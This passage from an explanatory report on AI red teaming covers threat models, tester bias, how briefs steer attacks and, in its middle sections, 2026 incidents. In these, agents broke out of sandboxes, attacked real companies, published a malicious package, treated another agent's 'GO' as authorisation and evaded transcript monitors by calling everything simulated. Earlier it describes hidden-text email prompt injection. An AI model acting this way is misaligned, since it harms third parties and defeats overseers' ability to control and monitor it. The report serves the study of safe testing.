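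A brief this narrow also misses other harms. Microsoft's version of the email attack has the same attacker and also uses hidden text, but the text makes the assistant show the employee a malicious link, which could install malware. A team that watched only for outgoing data would count that result as safe. CSET also warns that a tool for tricking an assistant into leaking data can't fully represent the risk of the same assistant destroying digital infrastructure on its own.

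### Why not test everything?

CSET compares the choice to hiring a team to break into a bank. A bank worried about burglars gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it worries more about someone talking an employee into opening the vault, it gives the team personnel files, and lockpicks would only arouse suspicion. The bank could test both threats, but it has to prioritize one to get thorough results.

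The same trade-off soon arises with the email assistant. Four kinds of people (outsiders, employees, suppliers and ordinary users), five tools and three kinds of asset make 60 combinations, so Ofcom's 55 days of attacking would allow less than a day for each. That is enough time to try familiar attacks, but probably not to find one like Microsoft's three-step attack, in which each step depended on what the testers learned from the previous one.

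Some teams pick a tool before deciding what to test, so they may test only what the tool can test. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and found that most of the evaluation tools run fixed prompts through a fixed process, so each has a threat model built in.

A reasonable compromise is for a mixed group to consider the whole system before the testers spend their days on the two or three worst possibilities. Many of Majumdar and colleagues' questions need only a meeting. The report should then list what the testers skipped, because "we tested the email assistant" implies far broader coverage than "we tested whether outsiders could extract data by email".

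### When a test reaches real systems

A red team can't learn what an agent will do with its tools unless it lets the agent use them. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that testers therefore run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the agents' access to outside systems. In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that agents had gone beyond their test environments. All of these organisations were measuring hacking skill, usually through capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Red teams that test agents inside products need similar environments and face similar risks.

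Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, misconfigured a test environment by leaving internet access open when its customers believed the environment was sealed. The instructions said there was no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents across six runs. In four of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. A third, unreleased model broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

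OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website through Irregular's environment, and Semafor reported that Meta was affected too. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Spot checks were unlikely to catch them. At the rate Anthropic found in its first search, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one.

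Irregular and Anthropic describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the instructions for the scenario with the matching name gave the target's internal addresses. Anthropic says none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both may be partly right, since a prompt can tell an agent where to find its target without telling it to leave other systems alone.

In OpenAI's own tests, agents escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI had tried to seal. They could install software through an internal package service, which had limited internet access. The agents exploited this service to send requests to the internet and also used it as a message board. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to a test called ExploitGym. They got in partly through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included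 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The message board also shows why testing agents one at a time can be misleading. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and ran the code.

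**Permitted access.** In AISI's own incident, the agents had internet access by design, not through a misconfigured network or an escape. AISI wanted them to be able to download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The instructions identified the practice networks but didn't say what the agents could and couldn't do with the internet.

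### When a model recognises a test

Artificial environments avoid these dangers but can distort the results. The simulated networks that AISI used to test an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model's success there couldn't show whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

The model may also work out that the setting is fake. In September 2026, Anthropic published a simulated version of the PyPI incident that gave the agent a task with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into another party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its written reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but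 the people it met there as bots or actors.

Here, recognising the test seems to have made the model behave worse, so the 82% may overstate what it would do in a setting it took to be real. A model could also behave better when it suspects a test, which Anthropic expects to become a growing problem. For example, if a model fails in 5% of real cases but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in three-quarters of test runs, its failure rate in testing would be 1.25%. There would then be a 28% chance of seeing no failures in 100 test runs, compared with 0.6% if the model never suspected a test. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks unless the team knows how often the model thought it was being tested. That rate can't be worked out from Anthropic's 76%, which covers only the runs that went wrong.

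Reading the model's reasoning helps, but it isn't enough. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original incident and made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation. The model acknowledged more possible harm but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This kind of experiment is a better check than the model's own account. If behaviour stays the same as the setting becomes more realistic, the team has more reason to trust the result.

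### Making the environment safer

The proposed safeguards work against different failures. The table gives a rough judgment of how each would have fared in the summer's incidents.

| Safeguard | Irregular's open connection | AISI's permitted access | OpenAI's escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the sandbox's connections before each run | Should have caught it | No help, as the access was intended | Limited help, as agents used unknown flaws |
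| Write limits as instructions | Might have helped | Might have helped | Doubtful, as some agents continued after noting that they might be out of scope |
| Confirm that the task has a permitted solution | Might have helped | Might have helped, though agents also strayed on solvable tasks | Probably useful |
| Monitor the run and stop it at a boundary | Probably useful | Probably useful | Probably useful |

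Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside testers. Anthropic recommends telling the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second becomes false if someone makes a mistake. It also asks testers to have the model try to break out of the sandbox before the real test, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This might find flaws that a settings check would miss.

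A team could extend this approach by testing in stages, starting with a sealed copy of the product and fake accounts, then allowing a few approved connections, and only then testing the live product. Three US agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 that would suit the middle stage. They include a strict list of permitted connections and a monitored gateway for all traffic, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

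Isolation makes tests less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, so Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access, although Semafor reports that the company has since cut off access entirely for the models it tests. Isolation also takes time that testers may not have. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, and the safeguards have to fit into that schedule. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its July incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most testing only around the start of October.

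Stop conditions define when a run must end, for instance when an agent reaches an unapproved address. Anthropic's new monitor blocks such an action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Hacking tests are hard to monitor because they consist of behaviour that monitors normally flag. A monitor can also miss actions if it relies on the model's own description of them. One that Anthropic uses to review transcripts flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Both companies say their newer monitors would have caught the summer's incidents, but they tested them on events they already understood,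 and unfamiliar incidents will be harder to catch.

Even good safeguards may fail unnoticed for months, so SC Media suggests that testers record the environment used for every run. Customers can then learn whether a fault affected their past tests, a right covered in the section on disclosure.

Testing after release is realistic because the product, its data and its users are all real. It can also find failures that earlier tests missed. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its incidents. But a failure may harm real people before the team notices it, so active attacks on a live product should use test accounts and avoid customers' data.

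Majumdar and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring after release because both systems and their users change. A change to the product should also prompt a new test. If the company in the email example later lets its assistant open shared documents, an attacker could hide instructions in a document instead of sending an email. The earlier test did not cover this attack, so the team would have to revise the threat model and attack the assistant again.

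## How the choice of testers affects what is found

After choosing a system and a threat model, a team has to decide who will attack the system and who will judge its replies. Two groups of testers given the same brief can report different findings, because people try the attacks they can think of and report the replies that seem wrong to them. Their findings depend on what they know, what they regard as harmful and what earns them money or credit.

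| Source of bias | Effect on the attacks tried | Effect on the failures noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Testers write in their own languages and about lives like their own | Nobody present may recognise an insult aimed at an absent group |
| Knowledge | A security engineer looks for ways around the rules, while a doctor asks about drug doses | Only someone who knows the subject can spot a wrong but plausible answer |
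| Views of harm | Testers leave alone the topics in which they see no danger | The same reply passes with one judge and fails with another |
| Rewards | Testers go after whatever pays soonest | Payment per success gives testers a reason to count doubtful cases |

### Experts, crowdworkers, communities and the public

Experts are most useful where other people would not notice that an answer is wrong. Most people would miss a wrong drug dose in a fluent paragraph, for example. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

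Testers' expertise can also narrow an exercise. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study based on interviews with practitioners, found that their academic backgrounds affected how they defined red teaming. One defined it as using one language model to attack another. A second, with a background in machine learning, disliked rewriting prompts. A team of such people might automate the whole exercise without asking whether manual attacks would find anything else.

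Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks through online platforms, are easier to hire in large numbers, and organisers can select them by age, gender or ethnicity. Members of an affected community know from experience what prejudice against them sounds like, but a randomly chosen crowdworker may not. In principle, the general public has the widest range of everyday concerns, but a public event attracts people with the time and interest to attend.

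People who set out to attack a model, whoever they are, tend to neglect what ordinary users complain about. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, sorted nearly 15,000 conversations into 20 topics. The conversations came from the study's own exercise, an earlier one by Anthropic, the 2023 contest at DEF CON, and ordinary users who had flagged them because the model behaved badly. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations users flagged but no more than 1.3% of those in any of the three exercises. DEF CON's testers often asked about the model's training, passwords and personal data, while Anthropic's often asked for help with crimes. Differences in the models' writing styles may explain part of the gap, and users also flag replies that are merely useless. Even so, bad advice can do harm, and these testers hardly looked for it.

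### Does it help to belong to the group under attack?

Weidinger and colleagues also studied whether personal experience of prejudice makes someone a better tester. In January 2024, 225 people in the United States held 8,360 English conversations with an unnamed model and tried to make it break its rules. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions named a group to target by race, gender or both. The researchers planned for half of these attacks to come from members of the targeted group and half from outsiders.

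Belonging to the group made no clear difference to the attackers' success. Members got the model to break the intended rule in 26% of conversations, and outsiders did so in 29%. Members got it to break at least one rule of any kind in 41% of conversations, and outsiders in 35%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The choice of judge made more difference. Judges from the targeted group said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other judges. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could again be chance. Judges from the group more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly flattering stereotypes, while other judges were more likely to cite a refusal or a disclaimer as a reason for judging a reply acceptable. Only 17% of the conversations had both kinds of judge, so the two groups were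 mostly judging different conversations.

The choice of attackers may still matter, because two groups with the same success rate could have found different failures. Weidinger and colleagues also gave every attacker detailed instructions, which probably reduced the influence of their backgrounds.

Kim and colleagues gave their testers more freedom. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans regard as less able than their peers from universities in the capital. Each tester had 45 minutes to get a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, to express this prejudice. The testers made 82 attacks and judged 52 of them successful.

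One tester, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some districts would hire only graduates of prestigious universities. The tutor had the model play such a parent gossiping after an interview. The model added, without being asked, that the candidate looked shabby and lacked confidence. An outsider could have written the same scene, but only after learning that such conversations happen. The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it shows how experience can give testers ideas for attacks, but not whether they find more problems as a result. For now, the case for choosing judges from the group concerned is stronger than the case for choosing attackers from it.

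### When judges disagree about harm

Researchers at Google measured how widely judgments of safety vary. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, and discarded 19 of them for careless work. In-house safety experts also rated the conversations. In 30% of cases the experts called a conversation unsafe while most of the other raters called it safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%.

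A larger study of images suggests that experts aren't always stricter. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. On images involving bias, raters trained in a safety policy missed many that the wider pool found harmful, and so did two automatic classifiers. The trained raters did better on violent and sexual images, perhaps because gore is easier to describe in a written policy than an insult is. Rastogi and colleagues didn't know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the people applying it.

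The differences between demographic groups were real but modest. A randomly chosen Black rater has a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the chance is 55%. Both gaps shrank when raters judged how harmful *other people* would find the image. Because the differences between groups are this small and people within a group also disagree a great deal, one recruit can't represent a whole group.

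Even when large groups differ little in their overall ratings, one group can object strongly to particular images. Safety teams often average three to five ratings per item, which can hide these objections. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly compared five ratings drawn from one group with five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that everyone else passed. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary sample, because the researchers chose images on which earlier raters were split.

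A hypothetical example shows how averaging across users can hide a group's objections. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users belong to a group, and 80% of that group but only 10% of other users find a certain reply degrading. Overall, 17% of users object. A majority of a five-person panel would object about 4% of the time if the panel were drawn at random from all users, and 94% of the time if it were drawn from the group. If a report gives only the random panel's majority verdict, that verdict will almost always be "safe", and readers won't learn that most of the group objected. Reporting each group's rate beside the overall rate would fix this, but it requires enough raters in each group.

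Some disagreement between raters comes from careless work. Aroyo and colleagues discarded raters who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. They acknowledge that more research is needed to separate sincere disagreement from disagreement caused by mistakes or badly designed tasks.

A group's disagreement with others is more likely to reflect a real difference in views if its members agree with each other more than with outsiders. In Rastogi and colleagues' data, agreement among Black raters aged 18 to 27 was about 1.4 times their agreement with everyone else. Random mistakes wouldn't produce that pattern. Single examples are less reliable. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes an image of a person with schizophrenia that three demographic groups rated mostly harmless and six rated completely harmful. Another image in the same work had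 only 25 raters spread across many groups, so a group's rating may reflect the view of just one person.

Judges' reasons for their ratings provide a second clue. Weidinger and colleagues had two judges rate each conversation on a four-point scale and explain their ratings. If the ratings were two or more points apart, a third judge with the same kind of expertise or background read both explanations and gave another rating, and the researchers kept all three. The explanations showed that some judges had interpreted the rules differently, for example on whether a story containing a stereotype "promotes" it. Clearer rules could settle that disagreement, but people could still disagree about whether a flattering stereotype does harm.

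The exercise took 1,614 hours of attacking and 1,622 hours of judging, so a budget for the attackers alone would cover about half of the work.

### What testers are rewarded for

Weidinger and colleagues warn that open-ended exercises push people towards familiar weaknesses, especially when organisers reward failures that are easy to identify. For example, in a contest that gives one point per success, a tester who can repeat a known trick every five minutes scores 12 points an hour. If finding a new kind of failure takes four hours on average, it would have to be worth 48 points to match that rate. Weidinger and colleagues avoided this problem by paying testers for their time, at or above the local living wage. Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, but it doesn't give testers an extra reason to look for new kinds of failure.

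Contest rules affect what testers look for, as the changes at DEF CON between 2023 and 2024 show. According to CSET (2024), the first contest offered accessible challenges in which people looked for one-off prompts that worked on several models. The second covered a single model, and a flaw had to be a significant departure from the model card, the document describing how the model should behave. Participants also had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce the bad reply. Judges worked through the weekend to review every report by hand.

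The stricter rules make the findings more useful to a developer, who can reproduce them. But testers need repeated trials and some skill with testing software to show that a reply is statistically likely, which probably discourages newcomers. The rules might also exclude a dangerous reply that appears only once in a thousand attempts.

Public events have another limit that scoring rules can't fix. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public exercises, found that the public could test only systems that companies had already built and had no direct say in systems still under development. A participant could report that a benefits chatbot insults claimants, but couldn't argue before it was built that claimants need a human adviser. The study also found that the events teach people how these models fail, which may justify holding them even when they uncover little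 that the developer didn't know.

### The psychological cost

Red teamers read disturbing material, as content moderators do, but they also have to provoke it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that playing the attacker causes its own kind of mental harm. It looks for safeguards in jobs with similar demands, including acting, therapy and conflict photography. Evidence on how often such harm occurs is scarce. In 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* found little empirical research on it and pointed out that volunteers and crowdworkers get only the support their organisers choose to provide.

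Kim and colleagues measured how testing a model for prejudice against their own group affects people. Distress rose sharply over the 45 minutes, by an average slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. Testers also came to think that others valued their group less, though their self-esteem held steady. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Successful attacks could hurt, since some testers took the model's insults for what society secretly thinks. One tester whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed of having repeatedly used painful memories to try to make the model call regional students inferior.

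The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from attacking and how much from reading insults. It also didn't follow the testers long enough to show whether the distress lasted. Most testers still spoke well of the experience, and 14 said 45 minutes was too short.

Kim and colleagues warned applicants about the content and guaranteed full pay to anyone who stopped early. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress during the sessions. After the attacks, testers had a break with guided breathing and a debriefing. Sessions therefore lasted 120 to 150 minutes, with at most 45 minutes spent on attacks, and each tester received $38. The researchers didn't test the safeguards separately, so a team on a small budget can't tell which matter most. Some safeguards cost almost nothing. Rastogi and colleagues, for instance, showed raters the prompt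 first and hid the image until they chose to see it.

Protecting testers can also change who takes part. Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. That was a sound precaution, but it may have excluded some of the people the prejudice had hurt most.

### How well the four remedies have been tested

Schwartz and colleagues list four remedies for tester bias: wider recruitment, broader data, surveys of testers' views of harm, and positionality statements, in which testers describe their background and standpoint. Other researchers have measured parts of the first three.

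**Wider recruitment** has the best supporting evidence. In Weidinger and colleagues' experiment, it changed judgments of hate speech but didn't clearly improve the attacks. It is also difficult. Even with Google's resources, the researchers missed their recruitment targets for non-binary people and for Asian and Hispanic men.

Microsoft is trying to recruit more widely through its External Red Team Alliance, launched in July 2026. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no single internal team can match the languages and regional knowledge that testing now requires. The alliance has two parts. In the first, Microsoft has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents. NYU (2026) and Pistorius (2026), writing for the University of Washington, each report a gift of $25,000. The gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories don't have to spend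 them on red teaming, and NYU's group studies the longer-term effects of highly capable models, not regional harms.

The second part fits the remedy better. Microsoft is building a network of specialists in particular languages, cultures and kinds of attack who can join its exercises. The announcement gives no results. Microsoft could test the network's value by publishing what these specialists found that its own team had missed.

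Broader data could mean more varied prompts or ratings from more varied people. Collecting either is expensive, so researchers have tried to simulate the missing people. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small language model to rate their images, and its ratings had almost no correlation with people's (0.02, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When they told it to answer as a member of a given group, the correlation rose to about 0.23, still far too low for the model to replace human raters. Larger models might do better.

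*PersonaTeaming* (2025) used a program to write attack prompts in the character of invented people, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother. The prompts became more varied and often more successful, but one version with only everyday characters succeeded less often than the ordinary method. The paper warns that the characters are far from real experience and sometimes stereotyped.

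**Surveys of testers' views** clearly detect differences, as the two rating studies show. *Just a strange pic* (2025) adds that free-text comments were indispensable for understanding why people chose their ratings. But these studies surveyed people who rate finished material, so they don't show whether surveying a red team before an exercise helps it find more. A survey could still alert organisers to gaps in a team. If nobody on it objects to jokes about disability, for instance, they know to recruit people who do.

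**Positionality statements** have been recommended, but none of these studies tested them. A statement might say that a tester is a nurse from Leeds who speaks Polish, has never used a wheelchair and worries more about bad medical advice than about swearing. This would help readers see which failures the team was likely to miss, though it wouldn't find those failures. Weidinger and colleagues note that very few red-teaming reports describe their judges' demographics. Similar information about the policy-trained raters would have helped Rastogi and colleagues explain why those raters overlooked so much bias.

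The main risk is to privacy. In a team of six, a published statement could reveal that a particular colleague is disabled or gay. Organisers can reduce that risk by making statements voluntary and publishing only a summary, but some information will then be missing. Weidinger and colleagues used a voluntary questionnaire and had no demographic details for about a tenth of their participants.

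## How instructions steer testers

Testers start with a brief, a set of instructions on what to look for, which limits what they can find. Ofcom's fictional team was looking for eating-disorder content, so however long it tested, it might not have learned whether the chatbot would encourage a child to meet a stranger. That limit was deliberate, since every team has to narrow its scope. But a brief can also steer testers in ways its author didn't intend, because people respond to a task's wording as well as its content.

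### The framing effect

Psychologists call this response to wording the framing effect. In the classic experiment, people choose between two treatments for a disease that threatens 600 lives. The first will definitely save 200 people. The second has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first. But when researchers instead say that 400 people will die under the first treatment, most people choose the second.

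Wording also affects open-ended work, which is closer to red teaming. In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) gave 76 students an hour to design a health app from a list of 25 features. Some students received the features as "ideas" that the app "might" include, and others as "requirements" that it "shall" include. Expert judges found the designs based on "ideas" more original and those based on "requirements" more practical. Red teamers might react the same way, producing competent, familiar attacks from a brief written as a checklist and stranger ones from a brief written as suggestions, but this is a guess because designing an app is a different task from attacking a model.

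Examples steer people more directly. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra et al., 2022) examined 14 collections of questions that crowdworkers had written for testing language software. On average, 73% of the examples in the workers' instructions shared one pattern of words, such as "how long did", and about 61% of the questions the workers then wrote followed the same pattern. In a test with ten participants, people used 10 patterns for one task and 9 for another when they saw no examples, compared with 4 and 5 when they did. Red teamers whose brief includes three racist jokes as examples may likewise produce mostly racist jokes.

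### Thirteen ways in which briefs differ

Feffer and colleagues ended their 2024 survey with a list of questions for organisers to ask when designing an exercise. In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues published a study of the instructions, one part of that design. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found thirteen dimensions on which instructions vary.

| Dimension | Range in practice |
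|---|---|
| Area of harm | Any bad behaviour, or one named field such as medicine |
| Length | One line to more than 500 words |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete worked attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, one line, or a list of categories with criteria |
| Testers' expertise | No requirement, or a professional licence |
| Target and access | A chat window, or direct software access to a working agent |
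| Rules of conduct | A list of forbidden actions, or an order to ignore ethical limits |
| Role | Attacking only, or separate roles for attacking, judging and reporting |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no label afterwards, or a score that guides the next attack |
| Format | Free text, or a fixed template |
| Limits | Thirty minutes to two weeks, or a maximum number of attempts |
| Timing | A live group event, or work done alone at any hour |
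| Incentives | Pay, prizes, or an appeal to help make AI safer |

Human testers and attack programs also tend to get different instructions. People usually get an objective and often a list of things they mustn't do, while designers more often tell an attack program that it is an expert bound by no ethical rules. Two teams can therefore test the same system for the same harm with almost entirely different instructions.

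### An experiment with 22,500 attacks

Feffer and colleagues then measured how some of these differences affect results. They started with five real briefs written for human testers, which they label Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI. The KAIST brief comes from the study in which Kim and colleagues asked students to draw out prejudice against regional universities. It is the shortest, at 73 words, while the AISI brief has 373.

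A language model rewrote each of the five briefs for three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the low-detail version mentioned only "physical harm", the medium one mentioned loss of life, and the high one added a request for instructions on making the poison ricin.

The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each version. It refined them with PAIR, an automated method that rewrites an attack based on the target's reply. The attacks were run against five openly downloadable models, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The attack success rates below are shares of attempts.

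| Kind of harm | Low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Only psychological harm follows the pattern in the overall rates, which suggest that a brief should be either vague or very specific. For the other two harms, success fell as the detail increased. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a grave danger makes a well-guarded model refuse. This explanation fits the results for GLM-5.2, one of the targets, where the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% at low detail to about 5% at the other two levels.

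Another explanation is that the instructions asked for different harms at each level of detail. For autonomy, the medium level asked for violations of copyright and other intellectual property, and the high level asked for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. The fall from 19.2% to 15.3% may just mean that models protect novels better than they protect a user's freedom to make decisions. A framing effect, strictly defined, requires the same task in different words, but much of what the experiment measured was the effect of assigning a different task.

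The other features of the briefs were associated with larger differences in success rate. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the brief contained examples and 14.4% when it didn't. The rate was 15.1% when the brief contained definitions of harm and 18.7% when it didn't. It was 18.0% for short briefs, 14.9% for medium ones and 19.2% for long ones.

### The brief compared with the target

Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the model under test shifted them by a factor of about 1.31. Upward shifts of these sizes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test.

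That conclusion depends on which models they tested. Adding a leading commercial model to the five open ones increased the variation between targets so much that the corresponding figure would be about 5.7 times. The choice of harm looks nearly as important as the choice of target only among models that are about equally easy to attack. Still, a company testing its own product can quickly rewrite the brief, even though it can't choose a different target.

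### How far to trust the results

The evidence is strongest for the kind of harm and the level of detail, because Feffer and colleagues assigned both. They only observed length, examples and definitions, which depended on the original briefs and how the model rewrote them. Anthropic's and AISI's briefs had examples, and Meta's and AISI's had definitions. Comparing 21.7% with 14.4% therefore means comparing two organisations' briefs with three others, which also differ in tone, rules and purpose. For instance, in Anthropic's brief people try to make a chatbot misbehave, while in Gray Swan's security professionals look for vulnerabilities in a computer system.

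The analysis also counts some briefs as having no definition when they contain one, because the rewriting model always received a definition of the harm and copied it into them. The gap between 15.1% and 18.7% is therefore not a clean comparison of briefs with and without definitions.

A repeat of the experiment, in which a stronger commercial model wrote the briefs and the attacks, gave mixed support for the original findings. The effects of detail and length remained clear. The effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically clear when the analysis controlled for other differences between the five original briefs. They became clear again when Feffer and colleagues removed that control, arguing that it overlapped too much with the features they wanted to measure. The argument is reasonable, but the overlap also means that five briefs are too few to settle whether examples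 and definitions have an effect.

The simulations used models instead of people as attackers, and the main model was not very capable. When given a brief about autonomy, it once proposed asking for an explanation of climate change as an opening attack. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger refusals in a safety-trained model, but it won't make a human tester reluctant to attack in the same way. They present the simulations as a reason to study human testers, not as a substitute for those studies.

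One model also judged all the replies, so a different judge might have produced different rates. Its verdicts were only yes or no, so successes of very different severity counted equally, such as a branding form that copied Red Bull's name and logo for a new drink and a story that described in technical detail how to extract ricin.

### Should testers get definitions?

If definitions do reduce the number of successful attacks, organisers face a conflict, because judges need definitions to label consistently. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. In the table, a score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

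| Instructions to the group | Average agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Use your own judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help. People who received it seem to have relied on their own views, as the first group did. Adding a one-sentence definition of "hate speech" to a red team's brief might therefore narrow the attacks without making the judging more consistent.

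One option is to give attackers a broad description of the harm and give judges the full guidelines with borderline cases. None of these studies tested this arrangement, and attackers would spend some of their time on replies that the judges then reject. It also doesn't suit exercises in which testers judge their own conversations, as the students in Kim and colleagues' study did, though those testers could attack first and read the guidelines before judging.

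### Using several briefs

Any single brief steers testers in some direction, so an obvious remedy is to use several. Among researchers using human testers, Weidinger and colleagues took this approach furthest. For each conversation, software filled in a template that told the tester which rule to break, how aggressively to attack, what situation to imitate (such as looking up information) and, for some rules, which group to target. The tester chose the topic.

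More specific instructions gave the organisers control over what was tested, but didn't obviously widen the search. The organisers compared their exercise with Anthropic's and DEF CON's, which had more open instructions. The three most common of the 20 topics made up 56% of their conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. Their testers concentrated on race, gender and medicine because the instructions covered those topics, while testers in the other two exercises concentrated on subjects that their organisers hadn't named as main targets. The comparison used existing collections of conversations, so the models and testers differed as well as the instructions.

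Systematically varying the instructions also showed that the model produced stereotypes more readily about women of colour than about white men, although it was no more likely to produce hate speech about one race or gender than another. A team using looser instructions could easily have missed this pattern. Detecting it requires enough attacks on each combination of race and gender, and testers who choose their own targets may not supply them.

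But testers can only keep so many conditions in mind, and Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five. They also warn that a rigid brief may prevent experts from using their expertise, and suggest giving them the generated instructions as a starting point. To address copied examples, Parmar and colleagues similarly propose showing each person a different random selection from a large, varied pool.

A team shouldn't choose among its briefs by success rate alone, because it would probably drop the one that produces the most varied prompts. In the 2025 version of *PersonaTeaming*, attacks written in the character of invented red teamers succeeded 89% more often than those of the ordinary method. The 2026 version of *PersonaTeaming* found that prompts were most varied when the invented characters were ordinary users. Variety rose by 13% and success by only 5%.

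Giving testers several briefs can broaden even a small exercise, but measuring which brief works better takes many attempts. A team needs about 430 attempts with each brief to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 21.7% and 14.4% at the usual significance level. At five minutes per attempt, that would take one person nine working days. Detecting a difference between 18.3% and 16.1% would take about 4,600 attempts with each brief, or 96 working days. Both estimates are too low, because they treat every attempt as independent, and one person's attacks tend to resemble each other.

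Reporting the briefs takes much less work, and without them a success rate is hard to interpret. When the exact text is too dangerous to publish, Feffer and colleagues recommend describing the instructions along the thirteen dimensions (see the section on disclosure). A team should also report results separately for each brief, because an overall rate depends on how many attempts each one received, and should choose the briefs before seeing any results. Feffer and colleagues recommend rewriting instructions to find more failures with little extra effort, but a company that wants a reassuring number could rewrite them to find fewer. If an exercise reports no privacy failures, published briefs would at least let readers see whether testers were asked to look for any.

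## How automated red teaming works and what it misses

Attack programs need a brief too. Once a program has one, it typically repeats the same loop:

1. Choose a goal, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to launder money.
2. Generate an attack.
3. Send the attack to the target and collect the reply.
4. Have a judge, usually another model, score the reply.
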